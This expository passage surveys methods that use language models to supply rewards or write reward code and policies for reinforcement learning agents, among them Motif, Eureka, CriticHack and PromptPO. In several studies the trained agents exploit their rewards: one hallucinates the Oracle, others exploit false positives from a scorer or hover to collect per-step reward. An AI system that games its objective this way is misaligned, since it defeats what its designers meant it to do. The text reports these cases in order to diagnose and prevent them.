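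An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards did better still. On tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth dungeon level, agents without Motif never succeeded, while Motif's agents made clear progress.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues think this is because the model favours events that are likely to lead to later success. Opening a door has no value in itself, but it usually leads somewhere new, and Llama 2 ranked messages about such events highly. The agent therefore gets a reward soon after the useful action instead of thousands of steps later.

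The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Motif's agent succeeded about 30% of the time when trained on Motif's reward combined with the task's own, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, a monster containing a hallucinogen, and eat the corpse. It then stood near another monster without attacking until it hallucinated that the monster was the Oracle. The environment counted this as success because it checks only what the nearby character looks like.

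An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. With Motif's reward added, the agent learned to survive and fight well enough to exploit an existing flaw. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that each produce reasonable behaviour can produce reward hacking when combined.

The wording of the prompt also changed the outcome. With a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The two prompts gave similar results on the ordinary score task, so a builder who compared them only on that task would have missed the difference.

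Deliberate changes to the prompt can steer the policy. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about the game, one that favoured gold led to 106% more gold, one that favoured combat led to 150% more kills, and one that favoured going downstairs led to 17% more descents.

### Acting compared with scoring

The 2024 study by Klissarov and colleagues compares using a model to choose actions with using one to score behaviour, in four environments with ten runs of each method. GPT-4o chose actions directly. For the scoring methods, the much smaller PaliGemma evaluated images and Llama 3 evaluated text, and the policy network never received the environment's own reward.

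| Environment | What the agent does | Scorer | GPT-4o acting, compared with preference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | Five difficult web tasks, such as ticking boxes | Llama 3 | About equal |
| Wordle | Guesses a hidden word from coloured clues | Llama 3 | Worse |
| NetHack | Explores the dungeon | Llama 3 | Worse |
| MetaWorld | Controls a robot arm through small movements | PaliGemma | Worse |

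GPT-4o's prompt included worked examples and instructions to reason step by step and to criticise and revise its choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Gemini Pro did about as well as GPT-4o, and adding the learned reward to GPT-4o's context made little difference.

Of the ways to produce a reward, only preferences worked in all four environments. Asking for a number from 0 to 5 did almost as well on MiniWob-Hard, where episodes are short, but much worse in NetHack. Embedding similarity did worst overall, and how well reward code worked depended on whether the program could read the state as symbols. Policies trained on preferences averaged 89.9 on a normalised scale, about as well as policies trained on rewards designed by people, which averaged 86.3. The MetaWorld part of the preference average uses a scorer that had received extra training.

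The preference rewards seem to have helped with credit assignment, as in Motif. In a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the reward model gave high scores for picking up the key and opening the door. The agent learned in a fraction of the steps it needed when the only reward was for reaching the goal. In Wordle, the scores matched the value function of a near-optimal player almost perfectly, so they already contained much of what PPO's value head has to learn.

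Acting may have gone badly because the models were poor at predicting what actions do. They did relatively poorly both at picking the next observation and at choosing which of two actions had led from one observation to the next. When a model had to write the next observation itself, it was right 65% of the time on MiniWob-Hard, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. MiniWob-Hard is also where acting worked, which fits the explanation, but three environments are too few to confirm it.

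The comparison of acting and scoring also mixes the effect of the model's role with the effect of training, because the policy network was trained in the environment and GPT-4o wasn't. An appendix partly addresses this by training the acting model too. The table shows success after a million samples and the number of arithmetic operations used, including those for the scorer.

| Method | Success | Operations |
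|---|---|---|
| Policy network, preference rewards | 72% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Acting model, imitating an expert | 87% | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Acting model, reinforcement learning only | 9% | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Acting model, imitation and then reinforcement learning | 65% | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

A trained acting model can therefore beat a policy network trained on preferences, but here it used about 350 times as much computation and a large set of expert demonstrations. The imitator scored 92% before reinforcement learning, which made it worse. Reinforcement learning alone scored low, unlike the trained text agents on ALFWorld and WebShop, and Klissarov and colleagues found that method very sensitive to its settings.

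The model that scores behaviour may also need training. On a MetaWorld task in which the arm sweeps an object into place, a policy trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues then trained PaliGemma to caption images of the task, using captions written by GPT-4o. About a hundred examples were enough to improve the policy substantially, and PaliGemma's scores on general image benchmarks barely fell. When they trained PaliGemma to control the arm itself, any large improvement on the task came with an almost complete loss of its general abilities. That loss matters only if the model has to do more than move the arm, such as talk to users.

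These experiments don't show which arrangement is better now, because all the acting models date from 2024 and newer ones have surpassed them. Klissarov and colleagues also allowed only each environment's basic actions. Choosing among ready-made skills, as SayCan's language model does, is easier than moving a robot arm a little at a time.

The two arrangements can be combined. *MaestroMotif* (2024) uses AI feedback to train an agent in several NetHack skills. A language model then writes a program that decides which skill to use at each moment, and tests the program before the agent runs it.

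### Labelling while the agent learns

Motif needs a varied set of observations to start. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues collected theirs from agents trained for a billion steps on the game score. Relying on the score is awkward for a method meant for tasks without a good reward.

A reward model trained on old observations can also score a changing policy badly. Klissarov and colleagues tried replacing Motif's repetition penalty with a prompt that asked the language model to compare sequences of observations and disfavour repetitive ones. This worked about as well as the penalty when the language model kept labelling new observations during training and the reward model could read a whole sequence. If either condition was missing, performance collapsed.

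Zheng and colleagues built ONI, a system that needs no starting dataset. While the agent plays NetHack, a language model on another machine labels some of the game messages the agent encounters. A reward model learns from each new batch of labels without holding up the policy. Over two billion steps, Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the total. The agent ran at 80% to 95% of its normal speed.

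They tried three ways of using the language model to reward messages. In the simplest, the model labels messages as helpful or not, the labels are stored in a table, and messages that aren't in the table get no reward. The second trains a classifier on the same labels so that it can also judge new messages. The third uses the model's preferences between messages, as Motif does.

The classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, where it still did well. Preferences had no clear advantage over yes-or-no answers, which suggests that a builder should try the simpler yes-or-no question first. This result doesn't contradict Klissarov and colleagues, who compared preferences with a score from 0 to 5. Zheng and colleagues expect preferences to help more later in the game, where the messages are more varied.

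When Zheng and colleagues discarded 99% of ONI's labels, the classifier did about as well as before, but the table did much worse. They also reran Motif and found that labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 worked no better than labels from the eight-billion-parameter version on the two tasks they compared. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had found that larger versions of the older Llama 2 led to higher success on a different task.

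### Reward models for robots

Events in NetHack come with text descriptions, but a robot usually has only camera images. Researchers therefore use vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to judge whether a robot is following its instruction.

General-purpose models have not scored behaviour reliably. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models by having each rate robots' progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 videos of real robots. No model did well across all the tasks. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general-purpose model judged whether a robot had finished its task, and in one nut-assembly episode it reported success well before the end. The policy trained on its judgements exploited such false positives and never learned to solve the task.

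One response is to train the scorer on robot videos. Most existing videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues used them to create examples of failure. They changed a video's instruction, or cut off the end so that the robot stopped halfway. Their two trained models, with four and eight billion parameters, came first and fourth among the 22. On a real robot, rewards from the larger model trained a better policy than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though human-provided rewards still worked better.

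Lee and colleagues also found that learned progress scores work better than learned verdicts of success or failure. In three simulated tasks, policies trained on progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on verdicts did much worse.

Other reward models combine several kinds of judgement. As *ProcVLM* (2026) describes it, Robometer learns from progress and success labels for single frames and from comparisons between whole attempts. RoboDopamine estimates the progress made between two moments and combines these estimates into a continuous reward. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses one model to estimate progress, detect completion and compare moments in time. Its rewards refine a policy already trained by imitation, which avoids the long early period when an untrained robot produces very little behaviour worth scoring.

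*TOPReward* (2026) avoids training the scorer. It estimates progress from the model's token probabilities instead of asking the model to write a number. The paper argues that open models can judge robots better than their written answers suggest, and it introduces a test set of 130 real tasks.

### When success and failure rise together

Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on saved episodes and the success of the policy trained on it. But an accurate reward model may still be unsafe to use, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack*. They fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead. Before fine-tuning, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

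| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, all three were an improvement. Luo and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran the trained policies on a real robot arm. After training with Robometer, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2%. With the simulator's measure, those failures reached only 10%.

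Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the only failures counted were wrong-drawer ones. Chance would give 50%. The overall figure was higher because in most failures the robot achieved very little, which is easy to recognise.

Training amplifies a failure if it scores better than the behaviour it replaces, even if success scores higher still. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, the ideal result of training is

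new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take initial shares of 17% for success, 14% for the wrong drawer and 69% for other failures, and suppose every attempt of each kind scores 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2 respectively. With β = 0.5, the new shares are 28%, 21% and 51%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow at the expense of the other failures.

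The behaviour that a failure replaces depends on the task. Luo and colleagues also tested a robot that had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy directly replaced stacking the red cube. They used the initial policy's scores to predict which of three arrangements Robometer would get wrong. Training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but not in the other two.

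Before any training, a builder can run this check on a set of attempts by the initial policy, sorted by hand or by a simulator into successes and different kinds of failure. If one kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check predicted correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, but it can reveal only failures that the initial policy already produces.

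They also found a fix for these tasks. Before scoring an attempt, the program redraws the video with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. With this change, Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix needs no new labels, but it needs a way to redraw the scene and wouldn't catch a robot that handles the right object in the wrong way.

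## Having the model write the reward function

When a reward is written as code, a person can read it before training starts and see which behaviour it rewards, which isn't possible with a learned reward model. Reward code also takes almost no computation to run. But code that looks reasonable can still train the wrong behaviour, so most methods train a policy on the reward and then revise the reward based on the results.

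### Eureka's search

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. They tested 80 of them per search, 16 in each of five rounds.

```
winner, summary = none
repeat 5 times:
    candidates = 16 reward functions from GPT-4, given the
                 task, environment code, winner and summary
    for each candidate:
        policy = train a new policy with PPO
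        score = task score of that policy
    winner = candidate with the highest score
    summary = statistics from the winner's training run
return the best candidate from any round
```

The prompt contains a short task description, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and the lines of the simulator's source code that compute the observations, extracted by a script. These lines name the variables GPT-4 can use, such as the position of an object or a fingertip, but don't include the reward that people wrote for the task. The function GPT-4 writes has to return the total reward and the value of each component. Some of the functions don't run, but on every task at least one of the first 16 candidates did.

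Each working candidate gets its own full training run. The program then picks the best candidate and summarises its training in text. The summary lists the value of each reward component, the success rate and the episode length at about ten points in training. The prompt also includes advice on reading these numbers. For example, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes.

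In one round on the humanoid task, the reward was the exponential of the robot's speed plus the exponential of its height. The speed component rose from 1 to 204 during training, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that height had little influence, so it divided speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials. It also added a penalty for using energy. With these changes, the same speed and height gave components of about 2.9 and 1.1. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

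For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the search five times, for a total of 400 training runs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

### The results, and the score behind them

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks. Nine were standard control problems, such as running or opening a cabinet, and 20 needed two robot hands, for example to pass an object or pour from a kettle. They report that Eureka's rewards beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% probably includes ties, since it corresponds to 24 tasks and the detailed results describe 24 tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the designers.

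The comparison between Eureka's rewards and the human ones is biased in both directions. People had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, which favored those rewards. But Eureka could try 400 rewards and keep the one with the highest task score, which was also the measure used in the final comparison. Five new training runs on the chosen reward reduced the effect of luck in that selection.

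When GPT-4 received only the task score, without the training statistics, the average result on the nine control tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of search also beat 32 first attempts, so revising a reward helped more than sampling new ones. Eureka could also improve rewards written by humans. On the kettle task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% with the designers' reward to 91%.

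People supplied the task score that ranks the candidates, such as forward speed for the humanoid, or whether the door has opened past a set point for the cabinet. Eureka automates the search for a reward that an agent can learn from, but a person still has to define success. The score alone is usually a poor training reward, because early attempts nearly always score zero. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reports that on the two-handed tasks, policies trained directly on the score succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 45.9% for human-written rewards and 55.3% for Eureka's.

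Any flaw in the score carries over into the search. One two-handed task is to push two blocks to their targets, but its score gives half credit for the left block alone and none for the right block alone. The humanoid's score measures speed but not how the robot runs. In a separate experiment, a person watched the humanoid and gave GPT-4 comments in place of the statistics. The resulting robot was a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait.

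A high score doesn't show that the code is right, either. While writing a reward for a hand that turns an object, GPT-4 added a penalty for fast spinning:

penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) if the speed is above 5, otherwise 0

GPT-4 described the term as a penalty for large speeds, but the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from close to 1 just above the limit to almost zero at a speed of 6. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, perhaps by luck, since each score came from a single training run. A person could have caught the mistake by reading the code, but not from the ranking.

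Text2Reward, another method from 2023, relies more heavily on a person's comments. The model writes reward code in a single call, given the goal and a compact description of the environment. A person can then watch the trained policy and describe what it did wrong, and the model rewrites the reward. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), Text2Reward's rewards matched or beat expert ones on most of the manipulation tasks tested. Comments can cover qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a natural gait. But somebody has to watch a policy after every revision, which would be impractical for 400 candidates.

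### When the reward pays for waiting

Suppose a robot has to pick up an object. The reward code gives 0.9 for every step the robot spends near the object, plus a bonus of 10 for picking it up, which ends the episode. The designer meant the 0.9 as encouragement. The robot starts near the object and has 200 steps.

- Hovering until time runs out earns 200 × 0.9 = 180.
- Picking up the object at step 50 earns 50 × 0.9 + 10 = 55.

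A good learning algorithm will therefore find a policy that hovers. Finishing at step 50 gives a higher return only if the bonus exceeds 135. Discounting doesn't fix the problem, since with γ = 0.99 hovering still returns about 78 and finishing about 42.

*Potential-based shaping* removes the incentive to wait. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher when the agent is closer to success, and pays for changes in it:

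shaping reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is that each potential appears twice in the return with opposite signs, once on entering a state and once on leaving it. Over an episode of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

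If the potential is zero once the episode is over, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does in between. In the example, let Φ = 0.9 near the object and γ = 1. Each step of hovering now adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the end of the episode subtracts 0.9. The agent earns −0.9 in total if it hovers and 9.1 if it finishes.

The proof covers only the optimal policy. A badly chosen potential can still slow learning, and shaping can't correct a faulty task reward.

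Language models rarely write rewards in exactly this form, but Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a bonus given only once comes close. If the agent gets 0.2 the first time it picks up a key, it gains nothing by dropping the key and picking it up again. They also found that a model wrote a repeatable reward of 0.02 for every step forward in a grid game where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

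Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. They labelled 49 reward functions that their method had sent back for revision, and 23 had this fault. Another 17 misused the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions or reading a field that didn't exist. The remaining nine were rare or mixed cases.

Rewarding the agent at every step isn't always a mistake. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet task gives at most 3 per step while the drawer is shut, however well the hand grips the handle. Once the drawer is open far enough to count as success, the drawer component alone gives about 2,400, so waiting at the handle is a poor choice. But if success ended the episode, an agent could collect more reward by holding the drawer just short of that point. A builder who reviews reward code should therefore check when episodes end, and compare the total reward for finishing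 with the total for stalling at each stage.

### Making the search cheaper

Most of Eureka's computation goes into training runs, and later methods try to avoid some of them or get more out of each. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, which writes one reward function at a time and revises it twice. After the first training run, CARD saves some successful and failed attempts. It scores them with each revised reward function and trains a new policy only if the successes usually receive more reward per step than the failures. Otherwise, CARD gives the comparison to the model, which tries again.

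Sun and colleagues reran Eureka and Text2Reward on the same 12 robot tasks as CARD. CARD matched or beat both on every task and used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. They counted 96 model calls for Eureka, but its own paper describes 80. With 80 calls, Eureka would still use about 39 times as many tokens as CARD. A third round of revision helped on two of the harder tasks but made results considerably worse on two others.

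CARD's check would miss the hovering problem. Sun and colleagues compare average reward per step so that long failures don't look good just because they are long. In the example above, hovering earns 0.9 per step and finishing earns 55 ÷ 50 = 1.1, so the reward function would pass the check. But training maximises total reward, which is higher for hovering.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training runs but chooses the candidates more carefully. Eureka always continues from the latest winner, so it can get stuck with a reward that has no room to improve. RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, as LATS does for actions. Each node holds a reward function and its training results, and the search can return to an earlier reward that looked promising. The model gets different instructions for different branches, such as to adjust the weights, borrow parts from the best rewards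 so far, or try something unlike the rest.

The tests covered 17 control tasks and allowed RF-Agent and Eureka the same number of candidate reward functions. On seven of the tasks, scores were scaled so that 0 is the result of training on the task score and 1 is the result of training on the human-written reward. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63.

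The cabinet task inflates these averages. Training on the human reward there barely beats training on the task score, so any real success produces a huge normalised result, nearly 11 for RF-Agent with GPT-4o. Without that task, RF-Agent would average about 1.34 against Eureka's 1.19 with GPT-4o, and 1.25 against 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini. The tree search therefore seems to help a weaker model most. On three of the ten two-handed tasks, Eureka with GPT-4o-mini didn't reach half the success rate of the human rewards even after 512 candidates, while RF-Agent matched the human rewards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reduce the number of training runs.

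Mo's CoUR method splits a reward into separate terms, such as speed and stability. The language model writes several versions of each term. If the versions differ a lot in wording and meaning, CoUR treats the term as uncertain and has the model rewrite it. A standard optimisation algorithm then tunes the numbers in each term, whereas in Eureka the language model does this tuning.

| Method | Tasks shared with Eureka | Eureka's result | New method's result | Cost compared with Eureka |
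|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD | 12 manipulation tasks | not given as one number | as good or better on all 12 | about 2% of the tokens |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 7 control tasks | 2.00 | 2.68 | same number of candidates |
| CoUR | 9 control tasks | 2.66 | 5.62 | not given |
| CoUR | 20 two-handed tasks | 55.3% | 65.6% | not given |

Results in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks and models differ. CoUR's 5.62 is also hard to interpret. Mo gives no results for individual tasks, so an outlier like the cabinet may account for much of the score. Tuning the terms separately improved the control results by only 12.4% over tuning them together, which is far too little to explain a score twice Eureka's. Mo measures CoUR's savings against reduced versions of CoUR itself. For example, it needed 20% fewer training iterations than a version that didn't look for uncertain terms.

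Two other methods try to give the model less to write. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short subtasks with simpler rewards, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules from existing rewards.

### Debugging a single reward

Wang and colleagues diagnose problems in the reward function and have the model fix them. They train a policy for 500 episodes on the first reward function, then apply simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the agent is probably collecting bonuses without doing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, the bonuses are probably too small. The model gets the code, the numbers and the diagnosis, and can revise the reward function up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes. This process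 takes one to four model calls and no GPUs.

They tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on small grid games. The table shows success rates, mostly averaged over ten runs.

| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup | FourRooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% | 0.1% | 27.2% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% | 18.9% | 17.7% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% | 19.9% |
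| Best of three first attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% | not given |
| Revised, numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% | not given |
| Revised, numbers and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% | not given | not given |
| Revised, full diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% | 23.3% |

Asking the model to improve the reward helped little when the prompt gave it only numbers. Most of the benefit came from a fixed list of common mistakes, which a builder can easily add to any prompt. Diagnosing the particular reward may have helped further, but the difference was within the noise. The difference between the full method and picking the best of three first attempts was also within the noise.

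On DoorKey-8×8, results varied much more between reward functions than between training runs. Ten training runs with the same reward function had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 across ten different reward functions. If an agent fails on a task like this, another reward function is worth trying before another training run. In FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way to a goal, every added reward made the results worse.

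The corrections worked badly on simulated running and hopping because these tasks have no success signal. The program recorded a success rate of zero alongside an average reward of around 2,000, so the rule for reward hacking fired in every round, and the model responded by removing parts of the reward that worked. On the hopping task, the revised rewards led to a return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent with the ordinary reward and the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stalled. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve results.

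False alarms also occurred on tasks that do have a success signal. In three runs on KeyCorridor, removing the reward-hacking rule raised the success rate from 71% to 100%. An agent that earns its first bonuses before it has learned to finish the task may trigger the rule even though it isn't reward hacking.

None of these tests includes Eureka, so they don't show that the method, with its small number of calls, finds rewards as good as Eureka's.

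### Doing without a supplied score

Even CARD needs a person or program to mark attempts as successes or failures. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, try to remove this requirement with LEARN-Opt, which has the language model write the score as well as the reward function. The user supplies only a written description of the system and the goal.

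1. The model writes eight reward functions, and the program trains a policy on each.
2. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a measurement and writes code to compute it from the recorded states and actions. It does this three times to produce three judges.
3. Each judge ranks the eight policies, and the candidate with the most votes wins.
4. The model revises the winner, and the same judges evaluate each new batch.

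Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, running each method ten times with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Eureka should have had an advantage, because it received the human-written score that was also used in the final comparison. Yet the best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the simulator's default reward on three tasks, including the cabinet task, where Eureka failed almost completely. Eureka was slightly ahead on the other two, within the margin of error.

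The average run was much worse, falling below the default reward on all five tasks for both methods. A builder who runs either method once with a model this small should therefore expect a poor result. Running it ten times brings back the original problem, because somebody has to choose among the results. LEARN-Opt can search without a supplied score, but Cardenoso and Caarls used the human-written score to pick its best results.

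A model that writes both the reward and the score can also make the same mistake in both. If it treats being near the object as success, the judges will give high scores to a policy that just hovers near it. Using three judges protects against an odd measurement from one, but less well against a misunderstanding all three share. Watching a few episodes of the winning policy is a simple check.

Demonstrations can also replace a score. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm looks for a reward that would make an expert's behaviour a good choice. This reward is traditionally a neural network, which is hard to interpret. GRACE (2025) has a language model write the reward as code from expert trajectories. The user needs to have these trajectories, and more than one reward can fit them. If every expert walks to the table and picks up the mug, a reward for standing at the table fits the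 recordings as well as a reward for holding the mug. Examples of failure, such as someone standing at the table with empty hands, would distinguish the two.

### Readable variables and real robots

Reward code can use only the data available to it. If the environment provides the positions of the gripper and the mug, the code can compute the distance between them in one line. If it provides only a camera image, another program must first find the mug. Robots with only a camera therefore usually need a learned scorer instead.

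Variables also need clear meanings. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to write a reward function for a robot turning a lock. The observation was a list of numbers with no variable for the lock's angle, so GPT-4 first left that part of the reward empty. In the next version it used one of four numbers that describe the lock's orientation, with a comment that this was a placeholder, and the policy did no better. The third version dropped the term and gave a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal position, and the success rate rose sharply. In Sun and colleagues' tests, 48% of Text2Reward's programs failed to run, often because of undefined variables, compared with 17% for Eureka and 12% for CARD.

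Adding information can lower the success rate. Wang and colleagues' environment described events in words, including events involving irrelevant objects. On KeyCorridor, five runs without these descriptions averaged 86.8% success, compared with 55.2% with them. Without the descriptions, the model could still read the agent's position and what it was carrying.

Reward code can use the simulator's exact values for every position and speed, even those a real robot can't measure, because the policy doesn't need the reward after training. The policy's own inputs must still be available on the real robot. Moving the policy to that robot is difficult because friction, weight and motor strength differ between the simulator and the world. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka only in simulation.

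DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, uses the language model to prepare for this difference too. It relies on *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. The method has three stages:

1. Eureka's search produces a reward and a first policy, with an added instruction to keep the behaviour safe.
2. The program runs this policy under many values of friction, gravity and similar quantities, and records where it still works.
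3. The language model reads these limits and proposes ranges for the final training.

Policies trained with DrEureka controlled a real four-legged robot, which could balance on a yoga ball. The second stage matters because ranges that are too wide can make a task impossible to learn, while ranges that are too narrow may not include real-world conditions.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, which reviews multi-agent systems, describes LAMARL as one of the few to go beyond simulation to physical robots. In LAMARL, a language model writes both a reward and a simple starting policy for a group of robots that must arrange themselves into a shape. The robots learned from far less experience, and sample efficiency improved by an average of 185.9%, but that figure reflects the combined effect of the reward and the starting policy.

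## Having the model write the policy as a program

When the model writes reward code, each candidate still requires a training run for a policy network. If the model instead writes the policy as a program, the builder can test a candidate by running it for a few episodes. The finished program acts without calling the model, unlike Voyager, and a person can read and edit it.

### Code as Policies

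Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had OpenAI's Codex model write robot programs from written commands. The prompt lists the functions available on the robot and gives a few example commands with their code. The new command follows as a comment, and Codex continues with a program. One command was to keep moving a red block to the right for as long as it was to the left of a blue bowl. In simplified form, Codex wrote:

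```
while x(red block) < x(blue bowl):
    move the red block 5 cm to the right
```

The loop checks the positions again after every move, so the robot can react to changes without another model call. An object detector supplies the positions, and a ready-made routine moves the arm. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, Codex writes that function too. Writing the missing functions raised the share of correct programs from 81% to 95% on 37 robot programming problems.

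Liang and colleagues compared policy code with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls. On familiar tasks with several steps, policy code succeeded 97% of the time and CLIPort 79%. With new instructions and new objects, policy code succeeded 80% of the time and CLIPort never did. CLIPort was better at familiar tasks that needed precise placement, such as putting blocks in a diagonal line (97% against 89%), but CLIPort almost always failed on new placement tasks, where policy code reached 62%.

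Codex writes each program only once. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* that the model gets no information about what happened on the robot, so it can't correct a program that fails. Later methods run the program, give the model the results and ask for a better version.

### How PromptPO searches for a policy

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their method PromptPO. Its prompt contains a reward function instead of a written command, and no description of how actions change the environment.

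1. The model writes an evaluation function that summarises an episode, for example with the lowest and highest values of quantities related to the reward.
2. It writes ten candidate policies, and PromptPO runs each of them in the environment.
3. The candidate with the highest return goes back to the model with its results. The model writes a reflection of three or four sentences that compares it with earlier winners.
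4. The model uses the earlier winners and reflections to write the next candidates.

If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and rewrites the code. The evaluation function only informs the revision, and the search selects candidates by their return. A badly written evaluation function can therefore slow the search, but it can't make the search choose a worse policy over a better one. With five candidates per round, the final policies were worse, and with twenty, the search needed more interactions with the environment.

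Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tested PromptPO with Gemini 3 Pro on 19 environments, with three runs of each. For every environment, they compared it with the best of the standard algorithms they had tried, such as PPO.

| Environments | Actions | PromptPO's final return | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseWorld, 5 random grids | Move one square | Equal on all five | Over 10 times fewer on average |
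| Point Maze | Push a ball | Equal | About 7 times fewer |
| Meta-World, 4 robot arm tasks | Move the gripper | Higher on one, equal on three | Fewer on all four |
| Insulin doses, pandemic rules, merging traffic | Dose, lockdown stage, acceleration | Higher on insulin and traffic | Over 60 times fewer on the pandemic task |
| MuJoCo, 6 simulated bodies | Mostly joint torques | Lower on four | Fewer on one of the other two, more on the other |

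PromptPO matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of the 19 environments and needed less than a tenth as many interactions in 11. The 15 include two NoiseWorld grids that neither method solved.

### What the model wrote

For the robots and Point Maze, the model wrote *proportional controllers*, which push harder the further they are from a target:

action = k × (target − current position)

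If a gripper is 10 cm from a handle and k = 0.5, it moves 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, and so on. The model only has to choose the target and a good value for k. This suits Meta-World, where an action moves the gripper directly. In most of the MuJoCo tasks, an action sets the torque on each joint, and walking requires many joints to work together. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill think this kind of fine control is difficult for current models.

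For insulin, lockdowns and traffic, the model wrote lists of rules and refined them from round to round.

In NoiseWorld, it wrote planning algorithms such as *value iteration*. This computes the value of each square s, meaning the best expected return from there, by repeatedly applying

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + V(s′))

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to square s′, and r is the reward for the move. Each move costs 1 point. If an attempt to leave a certain square works only a quarter of the time, leaving it takes four moves on average instead of one. A detour around it is worthwhile if it adds fewer than three moves. The program estimates these probabilities from earlier moves and plans again at every step, so the agent can adapt to a new grid without calling the model.

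### Had the model seen the tests before?

Most of the 19 environments are public, so Gemini may have learned about them, or even their solutions, in training. It reproduced the layout of the standard Point Maze map from memory, without internet access, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill switched to a new map. They also used a language model to search the generated policies for copied solutions.

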